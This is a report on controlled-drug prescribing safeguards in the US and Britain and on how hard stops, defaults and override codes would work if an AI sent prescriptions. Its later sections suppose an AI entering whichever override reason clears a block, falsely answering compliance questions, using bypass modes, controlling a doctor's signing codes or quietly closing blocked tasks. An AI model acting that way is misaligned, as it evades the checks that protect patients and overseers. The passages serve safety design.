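1. An approved outside organisation verifies the practitioner's identity and issues a signing credential. A hospital may do this for its own practitioners.
2. Two people give the practitioner permission to sign in the prescribing software. In a private practice, one enters the permission and the other, who must hold a DEA registration, approves it with their own credential.
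3. The practitioner or an assistant enters the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions. Software can fill in these fields.
4. The software displays the order, and the practitioner marks it as ready to sign.
5. The practitioner signs with two different factors out of three: something they know, such as a password; something they are, such as a fingerprint; or a device separate from the computer.
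6. The software stores a digitally signed record and sends the prescription. Any change to its required content on the way to the pharmacy makes it invalid.

An AI could fill in the order and send it after signature, but a registered person must review and sign it. Lexaris reproduces the rule that an employee or agent may communicate a practitioner's prescription to a pharmacist. Federal law defines an agent as an authorised person, so an AI is easier to treat as part of the practitioner's software than as a member of staff. Either way, the practitioner is responsible for what they sign.

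This separation can fail if the practitioner gives the AI too much access. The practitioner must keep sole possession of the signing device and not let anyone else use it. A doctor who let an AI agent control her computer and read the one-time codes on her phone would break that rule, but the pharmacy would still receive a signature that looked valid.

A doctor can use two-factor authentication once to sign several prescriptions for the same patient, but not for different patients. If an AI included a second opioid in a list of five prescriptions, a busy doctor could sign all five within seconds without reading them. Part 1311 sets no maximum dose, so the software could meet every signing requirement and still send an order for ten times the intended dose.

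### Prescribing without an examination

Ryan Haight died at 18 from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had obtained from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him in person. In 2008 Congress passed an act named after him that generally requires at least one in-person examination before a practitioner prescribes a controlled drug over the internet.

The DEA relaxed this requirement in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and later extended the temporary arrangements four times. In December 2026 it published a permanent exception, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DEA (2026) describes two new registrations. The basic one lets practitioners prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V by telemedicine, and the advanced one adds Schedule II for certain specialists.

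National Law Review's *DEA Special Registration for Telemedicine Rule* (2026) lists seven fields that qualify for the registration, including psychiatry, oncology, and hospice and palliative care, but not primary care or pain management. A neurologist can qualify but cannot use the registration to treat pain. The practitioner must verify the patient's identity and see them by live video, though some addiction treatment can be audio-only.

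These rules would block a business that used an AI to interview people with back pain and had a family doctor sign oxycodone prescriptions without examining the patients. The block will not apply immediately, because any DEA-registered practitioner may still prescribe Schedule II drugs by live video until 15 August 2027. Specialists who apply by that date may continue while the DEA considers their application.

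The rule does not apply to a practitioner who has ever examined the patient in person. That practitioner needs no special registration, and federal law requires no later visits. An AI-assisted service could have its doctor examine each patient once and then sign remote prescriptions for years, unless state law required more. The doctor would still have to find a legitimate medical purpose for each prescription.

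The DEA also dropped a proposal to register telemedicine platforms. Its new registrations apply to practitioners, so a company that supplied the AI but employed no prescribers would not need one. If the AI encouraged unsafe prescribing, the DEA could act against each doctor's registration, but the same software might keep drafting orders for other doctors.

### Prescription drug monitoring programs

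Pharmacies often update their state's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) within a day of dispensing a controlled drug. A practitioner or authorised assistant can look up a patient and see the drugs dispensed, quantities, dates, prescribers and pharmacies. Some health-record systems fetch this information automatically. These records can reveal "doctor shopping", in which a patient obtains prescriptions from several practitioners who do not know about each other.

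Many states require practitioners to check the PDMP before they prescribe opioids. A practitioner who finds another recent supply can usually still sign the prescription, so even a compulsory check is a soft limit. An AI could summarise the record but could omit an important entry. A safer design would have ordinary code add up the earlier supplies and display the total next to the signature box.

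Searching every state is still impractical. The DEA proposed a nationwide PDMP check for telemedicine in January 2025 and abandoned it after reviewing the comments and state laws. Under the final rule, practitioners who prescribe with a special registration must check:

- the patient's state and their own;
- any state that has a reciprocity agreement with either;
- any state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription.

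A patient who had collected tablets in a state outside this list could still appear to have no recent supply.

From January 2028, pharmacies must also report special-registration prescriptions to the DEA. National Law Review's *Drug Enforcement Administration Finalizes Long-Awaited Telemedicine Prescribing of Controlled Substances Rule* (2026) describes these reports as monthly. They may help investigators find a prescriber whose totals have risen, but they come too late to stop an individual prescription from being filled.

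A rule for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare for former members of the US armed forces, sets a hard limit on remote prescriptions of controlled drugs when patient data is unavailable. According to Healthcare IT News' *VA prescribers exempt from DEA's special telehealth registration*, a VA practitioner must check the patient's VA record and the state prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) before prescribing a controlled drug remotely. If either is unavailable, the practitioner may prescribe only seven days' supply until both are accessible. Epstein Becker Green reports that the government postponed the rule's start from February to 31 December 2025.

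A hospital could use the same fallback when its own records are unavailable, but its code would also need to limit the number of consecutive seven-day supplies approved.

### Medicare's checks at the pharmacy

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Private plans provide its drug cover, Part D. Since 2019, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has expected these plans to check opioid claims before paying them.

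If a patient has not filled an opioid prescription recently, for example in the past 60 days, the insurance plan rejects a claim for more than a seven-day supply. The pharmacist may dispense a seven-day supply, or the prescriber may ask the plan to cover the full amount. A pharmacist who knows that the patient already takes opioids can enter a code to clear the rejection.

A second check adds up the patient's daily dose across all opioid prescriptions and alerts the pharmacist at 90 MME. If one doctor prescribes 60 MME a day and another prescribes 40, each order is below 90, but together they trigger the alert. The pharmacist consults the prescriber and can then enter an override code. Plans may also block claims at 200 MME or more, and the prescriber has to ask the plan to lift that block.

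Patients with cancer pain or sickle cell disease and those in hospice, palliative or long-term care are exempt from these checks. Without these exemptions, plans would often block high doses that doctors had chosen deliberately.

The checks rely on the plan's own claims and control only whether the plan pays. A cash purchase creates no claim, so the plan cannot count those tablets. When a long-term opioid patient changes plans, the new plan has no record of earlier supplies and may wrongly treat the patient as a new user.

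An automated pharmacy would need to protect the override codes. If the AI that processes claims can enter the code for "prescriber consulted", it can clear a 90 MME alert without anyone calling the prescriber. The pharmacy could reserve those codes for a pharmacist's login and require the pharmacist to record the prescriber's name and the time of the conversation.

### Wholesale orders and national production

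Drug wholesalers limit pharmacies' orders of controlled drugs. Federal rules (21 CFR 1301.74) require wholesalers to detect suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency, and report them to the DEA. The rules don't set a numerical threshold. Wholesalers commonly set one for each pharmacy and drug, based on the pharmacy's past purchases and the size of its business. Under a 2022 settlement with most US states, the three largest wholesalers block orders above these thresholds. A pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold, and the wholesaler's compliance staff decide whether to grant it.

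A threshold could catch a fault that checks on individual patients would miss. Suppose an AI wrongly issues 1,000 renewals of 60 tablets each. If one mail-order pharmacy handles them all, it needs 60,000 extra tablets and would probably exceed its threshold. If 1,000 pharmacies handle one each, each would need only 60 extra. A block may also leave the drug out of stock for later patients with valid prescriptions.

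Each year the DEA sets a national quota for the total amount of each Schedule I and II substance that manufacturers may produce, based on estimates of medical need, past sales and stocks. It divides the total among manufacturers, who may not exceed their individual quotas, and can revise the total during the year. These quotas are much too coarse to prevent an individual overdose, and they do not cover tramadol or buprenorphine, which are in lower schedules.

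| Limit | Hard or soft | Data it uses | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Schedule II refills | Hard | The drug's schedule | Nobody; the practitioner must issue a new prescription |
| 90-day total for multiple prescriptions | Hard for one practitioner | Days' supply and filling dates | Nobody |
| Legitimate medical purpose | A judgement with no numerical limit | What the practitioner and pharmacist know | Nobody may waive it, but they may judge it wrongly |
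| Pharmacist's refusal | Hard at that pharmacy | The prescription, the pharmacy's records and any PDMP search | The pharmacist who refused; another pharmacist may disagree |
| Two-factor signing | Hard | The practitioner's credentials and access rights | Nobody |
| PDMP check | Usually soft | Supplies reported by pharmacies | The practitioner |
| Part D seven-day limit | Hard for the claim | The plan's claims | The plan, or a pharmacist who confirms earlier opioid use |
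| Part D alert at 90 MME | Soft | The plan's claims from all prescribers | The pharmacist, after consulting the prescriber |
| Optional Part D block at 200 MME | Hard for the claim | The plan's claims from all prescribers | The plan, at the prescriber's request |
| Wholesaler's threshold | Hard for the order | The pharmacy's purchases | The wholesaler's compliance staff |
| Production quota | Hard for the manufacturer | National estimates of need, sales and stocks | The DEA |

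Only the Medicare checks compare a patient's total daily dose with a number. None of the limits measures whether the patient can tolerate the dose.

### The dispute over whether software may prescribe

Most of these rules assume that a human prescribes. Utah waived some state rules to test AI prescription renewals in a pilot that excludes pain and ADHD drugs. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen questioned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 whether federal law allows the pilot.

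Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* describes two legal objections from Gerke. The first is that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires refills to be authorised by a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a licensed human. The second is that the AI may be a medical device, in which case the FDA would normally have to authorise it before use, even in a pilot. A state can waive its own rules but not these federal requirements.

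States, not the federal government, license doctors and decide which other professions may prescribe, so a defender of Utah could argue that the phrase "licensed by law" lets a state add software to the list. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* quotes Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, as saying that Utah handles "the state's authority" and leaves the FDA to decide its own position. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana.

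*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot a measured step and cites the shortage of doctors and the cost of renewing a prescription in its favor. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

Gerke's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "practitioner" better. The states explain who grants the licence, but they still have to show that a program can be a practitioner. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, considers the point unclear and says that Congress or the courts may have to settle it. If the FDA chose not to act, the pilot could continue, but a pharmacist in another state would still have to decide whether its prescriptions were valid there.

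The case for state authority is much weaker for controlled drugs. The Controlled Substances Act adds a federal registration requirement, and DEA rules require an individual practitioner to sign the prescription personally. A Utah waiver cannot remove those requirements. Even if the FDA took no action against an AI that prescribed blood pressure tablets, the AI could not lawfully sign a prescription for oxycodone.

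### H.R. 238 and the FDA's position in 2026

Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, on 7 January 2025. According to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, the bill would let an AI count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill was still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late July 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

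Schweikert argues that medical knowledge is growing quickly and that technology can reduce paperwork and help patients take their medicines. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) also reports objections from doctors. Stephan Fihn of the University of Washington called the bill premature because it covers both low-risk and very high-risk drugs. The bill does not specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a doctor would have to review its decisions. Schweikert's similar 2023 bill never left committee.

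A court might decide that Utah's pilot does not meet the requirement for a state statute, because an executive agency authorised it under a general AI law. H.R. 238 also amends only the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As introduced, it would leave the DEA's registration and signing rules in place, so an AI that qualified as a prescriber would still have no clear route to prescribing opioids.

The bill's title calls it a clarification, which fits the view that a state can already authorise an AI prescriber. Gerke calls it a change, which implies that current law does not allow AI prescribers, but a court would not have to follow either description.

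The FDA has not settled the question either. In January 2026, it declined to comment on Utah's pilot and said the issue was outside its regulatory purview. On 18 August, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This suggests the FDA may now think it could regulate AI prescribing.

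Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It asks 26 questions, some about AI agents, and comments were due by 19 October. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. For an opioid prescriber, that approach would mean that some errors came to light only after patients had taken the drug.

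*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

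The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press report, says that Texas and Wyoming have also relaxed rules for AI companies. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills to license medical AI services.

### Controlled prescriptions in Great Britain

Britain relies more on professional guidance to limit quantity. The Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001 place oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl in Schedule 2 and tramadol and buprenorphine in Schedule 3. A prescription for any of these drugs is valid for 28 days and must state the total quantity in words and figures. Government guidance strongly recommends prescribing at most 30 days' supply, a soft limit that prescribers may exceed if they can justify it.

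Britain is stricter than the US about repeat supplies of some opioids. National Health Service (NHS) rules do not allow repeat dispensing for drugs in Schedules 2 and 3, so a patient needs a new signed prescription for each supply of tramadol, a Schedule 3 drug. In the US, where tramadol is in Schedule IV, one signature can cover the first supply and five refills, which is 180 days of treatment if each supply lasts 30 days.

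British prescribers also have no direct equivalent of a PDMP. NHS bodies analyse dispensing data to find unusual prescribing, but usually after the patient has received the drug. An online service that cannot see a patient's NHS record might therefore miss an opioid prescribed by the patient's own doctor.

The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professions whose members may prescribe, including doctors, dentists and qualified nurse and pharmacist prescribers, but do not list software. An AI can draft a prescription for one of these professionals, who signs an NHS electronic prescription with a personal smartcard or similar credential. The government would have to change the regulations to let an AI prescribe in its own name, because no local authority can waive them as Utah waived its state rules.

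## Hospital trials and field studies of hard limits

Hospitals have been building hard limits into their ordering software for about two decades, and researchers have measured how prescribers respond. The most informative trial involved a blood thinner rather than an opioid. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a computer block that stopped clinicians from ordering the blood thinner together with one other drug.

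### A block on warfarin with an antibiotic

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Patients who also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the university's hospital already called clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

In the trial that Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to one of two groups. One group continued to get the pharmacist's call. For the other, the software blocked the order and displayed an alert saying the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

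The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. The second option needed no one else's approval, but clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. For the comparison group, they counted the orders that would have triggered an alert.

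| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinicians involved | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure compares odds, which makes the effect look larger than a comparison of proportions would. Clinicians reordered after 42.8% of the alerts, compared with 86.5% in the other group, so the block roughly halved reordering. The 10-minute window may also have favoured the alert, because a pharmacist's call could come after it closed. The alert worked best in its first three months and then steadily weakened, although the two groups still differed at the end.

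The university's ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored it every month. After six months, it stopped the trial because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four patients:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
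- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. But the delays affected four of 52 patients, about 8%, which is a high rate of disrupted treatment for a safety measure. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled.

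An opioid limit would face the same problem. Warfarin and the antibiotic were right for some of the patients whose orders the software blocked, and an opioid limit could likewise block a high dose of oxycodone that is right for a patient who has taken it for years. That patient could spend a three-day delay in withdrawal.

### Reviews of hard stops and other alerts

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. Other papers use the term more loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*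 distinguishes hard stops that need only a click from those that restrict the order itself. A hospital that reports good results from "hard stops" may therefore have tested only alerts that require a response.

Most of the 32 articles that Powers and colleagues reviewed reported improvements in the care they measured. Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises the few direct comparisons with soft stops, which a user can pass by entering a reason. Hard stops did better in three of four studies. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds of alert improved renewal rates and neither did better. No study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so the review cannot show whether the extra force of a hard stop is worth the extra delays.

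The review also describes how staff avoid hard stops. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They recorded it no more often than before, and some stopped using the note template. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In a third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

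False entries are especially dangerous for opioid limits that depend on the patient's history. If the software allows a higher dose for patients with established tolerance, a busy doctor could tick "opioid-tolerant" to get an order past the block. The next prescriber would then see a tolerance that the patient might not have. If the software calculated tolerance from dispensing records, doctors would not need to enter it themselves.

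In a more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) covered all kinds of prescribing alerts and found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. Randomised trials reported a clear benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked it over time (50 of 56).

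The gap matters most for dose checks, the alerts most similar to a dose cap. Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of dose-range checking in seven studies. The six non-randomised studies found a benefit, but the one randomised trial did not. One trial is not enough to show that dose checks fail, especially since its alerts may not have been hard stops. The six positive results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because few studies of this type accounted for seasonal changes in prescribing.

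Bell and colleagues also cite several studies of opioid alerts, with mixed results:

- An alert about excessive opioid doses reduced dosing for eye conditions.
- In a large randomised trial by Rolfzen and colleagues (2023), alerts based on how much opioid patients had taken in hospital did not reduce prescribing after surgery.
- Alerts about prescribing opioids together with benzodiazepines had no effect in one study. In another, of high-risk veterans, fewer patients received both drugs after the alert was introduced.

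Bell and colleagues also include a study of hard stops on doses. In that 2017 study, by Balasuriya and colleagues, dose checks with both hard and soft stops reduced prescribing errors in a children's intensive care unit. Children's doses depend on weight, so a misplaced decimal point can produce an order far outside any normal range, which a fixed limit can easily catch. Dangerous opioid doses in adults are much harder to catch this way, because the same dose can be fatal for one person and routine for another.

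Only 11 of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. In one of the strongest, Bakker and colleagues (2024) adapted alerts about dangerous drug combinations to intensive care and introduced them at Dutch intensive care units at different times, in random order. Doctors prescribed fewer high-risk combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

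Some hospitals remove an option from the ordering screen instead of showing an alert. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions* describes hospitals that did this with certain laboratory tests, and the number of tests fell in every study. Removing a test this way is like taking a drug off the formulary. It works without having to persuade doctors, but a doctor who needs the missing test has to find another way to order it.

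### Default quantities for opioids

A default is the number that prescribing software puts in the quantity box before the prescriber types anything. Hospitals can change it at almost no cost, and several have lowered it for opioids.

In May 2017, the Yale New Haven Health System cut its default opioid prescription from 30 pills to 12. Researchers compared prescriptions after ten common outpatient operations in the three months before and after the change (Psychiatric News, 2018). *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx. Half the sites switched to a default of 10 tablets for patients with no recent opioid prescription, and the others kept their old settings, typically 30 or a blank box. *Reduction in Opioid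 Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines a Memphis emergency department that removed a 20-tablet default in 2018, so prescribers had to enter a number themselves.

| Setting | Change to the default | Tablets before | Tablets after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven | 30 to 12 | Median 30 | Median 20 |
| Bronx, sites with the new default | Typically 30 or blank, to 10 | Mean 32.2, median 15 | Mean 25.3, median 10 |
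| Bronx, comparison sites | None | Mean 45.1, median 15 | Mean 34.7, median 12 |
| Memphis | 20 to blank | Mean 18.2, median 20 | Mean 15.4, median 12 |

The average at the Bronx comparison sites fell by 10.4 tablets with no change to the software, more than the 6.9-tablet fall at the sites with the new default. American doctors were already becoming more cautious about opioids. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default itself reduced the average by 2.1 tablets. The Yale and Memphis studies had no comparison sites, so some of their reductions might have happened anyway.

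In the Bronx, the new default had a clearer effect on the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer. That share rose from 38.3% to 54.1% with the default and from 28.4% to 36.0% without it, an adjusted difference of 7.6 percentage points. Unlike the warfarin alert's effect, this one did not fade over the 18 months after the change. A default doesn't interrupt anyone, which may be why people don't learn to dismiss it.

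Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, measured how closely prescribers follow the default. They changed it at random every four weeks in two Californian emergency departments, using 5, 10, 15 or a blank box, and analysed 4,320 prescriptions. The prescribers did not know about the study. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription. By that estimate, cutting the default from 20 to 5 would remove

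15 × 0.19 ≈ 2.9 tablets

which matches the observed difference between those two settings. When the researchers accounted for other factors, the effect fell to 0.08 tablets, or 1.2 tablets for the same cut.

A hard limit of 5 tablets would have kept every prescription to 5 or fewer, whereas a default only suggests a number. Fernandez (2020), in *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*, notes that the doctors could raise or lower it as they saw fit. UPI (2018) reports that the share of 30-pill prescriptions at Yale fell from 40% to 13%, but the median of 20 was still well above the new default of 12. In the Bronx, nearly 46% of prescriptions exceeded the default of 10 tablets. The average was more than double the median, which means that a small number of very large prescriptions accounted for many of the tablets. A safety limit most needs to catch those prescriptions, but a default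 doesn't stop a prescriber from entering 120 tablets.

The effect also varies by site and specialty. *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* reports that a 15-pill default raised the share of 15-pill prescriptions from 15.9% to 37.2% at one site. At another site, the share rose from 4.1% to 7.2%, which could have been chance. In Memphis, surgical residents barely changed their prescribing after the default disappeared, while emergency doctors wrote for about five fewer tablets per prescription.

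Defaults can also be too low. In the Bronx, patients with the new default did not ask for more opioids or visit hospital more often overall. But patients on Schedule II opioids such as oxycodone were 4.8 percentage points more likely to need another prescription than those on weaker drugs, and 1.7 points more likely to visit an emergency department. These comparisons were exploratory, and the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, some patients left with too few tablets even though their doctor could have prescribed more, and a hard limit at the same number would probably leave more patients short.

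A badly chosen default may even increase the amount prescribed. The drop in Memphis suggests that the old default of 20 had led doctors to prescribe more than they otherwise would have. In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, two emergency departments replaced a blank box with a default of 10. The share of 10-tablet prescriptions rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, while the share of 20-tablet prescriptions fell from 22.8% to 16.1%. A default of 30 might instead have increased large prescriptions.

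### Drug libraries in infusion pumps

The drug library in a smart infusion pump usually has separate soft and hard limits for each part of the hospital, because a dose that is normal in intensive care may be dangerous on an ordinary ward. The nurse selects the ward, the drug and its concentration, then enters the dose.

Suppose a ward's entry for continuous morphine has a soft limit of 5 mg an hour and a hard limit of 10 (figures for illustration only). A nurse could override the warning at 7 mg an hour, but if she meant to enter 5.0 and typed 50, the pump would block the infusion.

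But many pumps have a basic mode, in which the nurse enters only a volume and a rate. The pump then has no record of which drug is in the bag, so it cannot apply either limit. At 1 mg of morphine per millilitre, a rate of 50 ml an hour delivers 50 mg an hour without an alert. A nurse can also choose the wrong entry, such as the intensive care list on an ordinary ward. The pump then applies a higher limit and can accept a dose that the ward's limit would have flagged.

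In the controlled trial of smart pumps that Rothschild and colleagues published in 2005, staff often bypassed the library. This makes the results of such trials hard to interpret, because a pump can do its job perfectly and still prevent few errors. If the library catches 95% of tenfold dosing errors and nurses use it for 80% of infusions, it catches

0.95 × 0.80 = 76%

of such errors, assuming they are equally common with and without the library. They probably are not, since a nurse is most likely to skip the library when she is in a hurry. If half of the errors occurred in infusions that bypassed it, the library would catch only 47.5%.

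A hospital that wants to know whether its limits work needs to check its pump records for both the share of infusions that use the drug library and what nurses do after each alert. The alert responses alone can mislead. If nurses override only 5% of alerts but run half of all infusions in basic mode, half of the infusions have no dose limit despite the low override rate.

### Overrides at dispensing cabinets

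An automated dispensing cabinet is a set of locked drawers on a hospital ward. A nurse logs in, chooses a patient and selects a drug. Usually, the cabinet releases only drugs that a pharmacist has checked for that patient. An override lets the nurse take a drug before that check, so that a patient in an emergency does not have to wait.

Unlike a nurse who overrides a pump's warning that a dose is unusual, a nurse who overrides a cabinet may have seen no warning, because the pharmacist who would have noticed the problem has not looked at the order.

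Hospitals can restrict overrides to a short list of drugs. Naloxone belongs on it, because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a pharmacist. Opioids are a harder choice, since severe pain can also be urgent. One compromise is to allow one low dose of an opioid by override and require a pharmacist for anything more.

Override rates at dispensing cabinets depend heavily on which withdrawals the hospital counts. If nurses make 1,000 withdrawals and 20 are overrides, the overall rate is 2%. If 50 of those withdrawals are opioids and 10 of the 50 are overrides, the opioid rate is 20%. Auditors should also check whether a doctor's order for the same drug and dose followed each override. After an emergency, that order usually comes soon. An override that never gets a matching order could be an error or a theft.

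### Alert fatigue and override rates

People who see too many unimportant warnings begin to ignore all of them, a problem called alert fatigue. Electronic health records now produce alerts for 6 to 8% of orders, according to Bresnick, and clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of them. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Careful doctors can have override rates as high as careless ones. If 100 alerts include 10 dangerous orders, a doctor who stops only those 10 has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who stops 10 at random has the same rate but lets through about nine of the 10 dangerous orders. Telling the two apart requires reviewing the orders to judge which alerts were correct. Bell and colleagues report that many alerts are not clinically relevant, so a large share of overrides may be reasonable.

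A hard limit needs more accurate data than a warning does. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* tested alerts for blood thinners in 2022 and 2023. Of 243 alerts, 16 (6.6%) were false because the record was incomplete. A doctor can dismiss a false warning in seconds, but hard limits would have blocked those 16 prescriptions until somebody corrected the record or approved the order.

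In both trials and everyday practice, a block changes behaviour more than a warning does, as long as people actually meet it. They meet it less often on an ordinary ward than in a trial. Researchers running a trial choose one or two well-defined rules and check the results every month. Ward staff work with the same rule alongside hundreds of others, and they have time to find ways around it, such as the note template without the compulsory question or the pump mode without the drug library. A hospital should therefore expect less benefit from a new opioid limit than the best trials suggest, and should look for new workarounds in the first few months.

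### When an AI sends the orders

Alert fatigue in the human sense would not affect an AI, but the 57.2% success rate in the warfarin trial does not transfer to an AI either. That rate measures how often doctors accepted a block they could get around, which depends on their training, workload and fear of a mistake. A model might give up after every block or always keep trying, and a new version could suddenly change that behaviour.

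Defaults carry over least to AI prescribing. They work because busy people leave a number alone when it looks reasonable, but an AI that fills in every field of an order replaces the default each time with no extra effort. A number already in the field might still influence a model, just as the answer options in the surgery cases changed how much opioid models chose to supply. That influence would be accidental, so it would not be a dependable safeguard.

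Workarounds that depend on what the requester enters would remain if an AI made the request, and could get worse. In the warfarin trial, a clinician could clear the block by naming a particular infection, and few did. An AI that had learned which reason works could enter it for every patient. In North Carolina, some prescribing software asked doctors to tick "yes" or "no" to whether they were complying with the state's opioid law. A doctor may hesitate before ticking a false "yes", but the question gives no protection if the AI can answer it. A pump's basic mode and a cabinet's override button would also let an AI bypass the limit. An AI should have no access to any of these workarounds, and a human should supply any fact that unlocks a higher dose.

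Removing a drug from the list of possible orders, or setting a cap that can't be bypassed, should work as well for an AI as for a doctor.

The treatment delays also carry over to AI prescribing, because they depend on the patient's needs and not on who placed the order. They may also be harder to notice. A doctor whose order is blocked usually knows the patient and may remember to call the pharmacy. An AI could record the block and close the task, leaving the patient without warfarin or oxycodone until they complained or fell ill.

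A rate of delay that is hard to notice in one hospital could affect many patients when one AI system handles renewals for a whole state. In the warfarin trial, 342 of 8,826 prescriptions (about 3.9%) triggered an alert or would have done. At that rate, an AI's limits would block about 3,900 of 100,000 renewals. If 4 in every 194 of those blocked orders led to a delay like the ones in the trial, about 80 patients would be affected. The trial had too few delays for a precise estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 200. An opioid limit would also block a different share of orders.

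Someone also has to review the blocked orders. At five minutes each, 3,900 orders would take a pharmacist 325 hours, or about eight working weeks. If most were harmless, the pharmacist would have good reason to start approving them quickly, and alert fatigue would then affect the person meant to check the AI. A hospital could measure this by occasionally adding a test order with a known dangerous dose to the queue and cancelling it before it reached a patient. If pharmacists approved the test orders, the hospital would need to block fewer harmless orders or hire more reviewers.

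## Population studies of opioid dose and supply limits

The hospital studies mostly counted orders and tablets. Testing whether a dose limit prevents deaths requires far more patients, because fatal overdoses are rare even among people who take opioids. Of nearly 2.2 million North Carolina residents with an opioid prescription in 2010, 478 died of an overdose involving an opioid painkiller, about one in 4,600.

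### Overdose rates at different doses

In *Opioid prescriptions for chronic pain and overdose* (2010), Dunn and colleagues followed 9,940 members of a US health plan who took opioids for chronic non-cancer pain. They calculated each patient's average daily dose over the previous 90 days from pharmacy data and confirmed overdoses from medical records. The annual overdose rate was 0.2% among patients on 1 to 20 mg of morphine equivalents a day, 0.7% among those on 50 to 99 mg, and 1.8% among those on 100 mg or more.

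The study recorded only 51 overdoses, six of them fatal, so these rates are imprecise. The estimated risk at 100 mg or more was 8.9 times the risk in the lowest group, but the true ratio could plausibly be from 4 to 20. Kraemer notes in *Overdose in Patients Prescribed Opioids* that patients on less than 50 mg had more overdoses in total than those on higher doses, because many more patients were on the lower doses.

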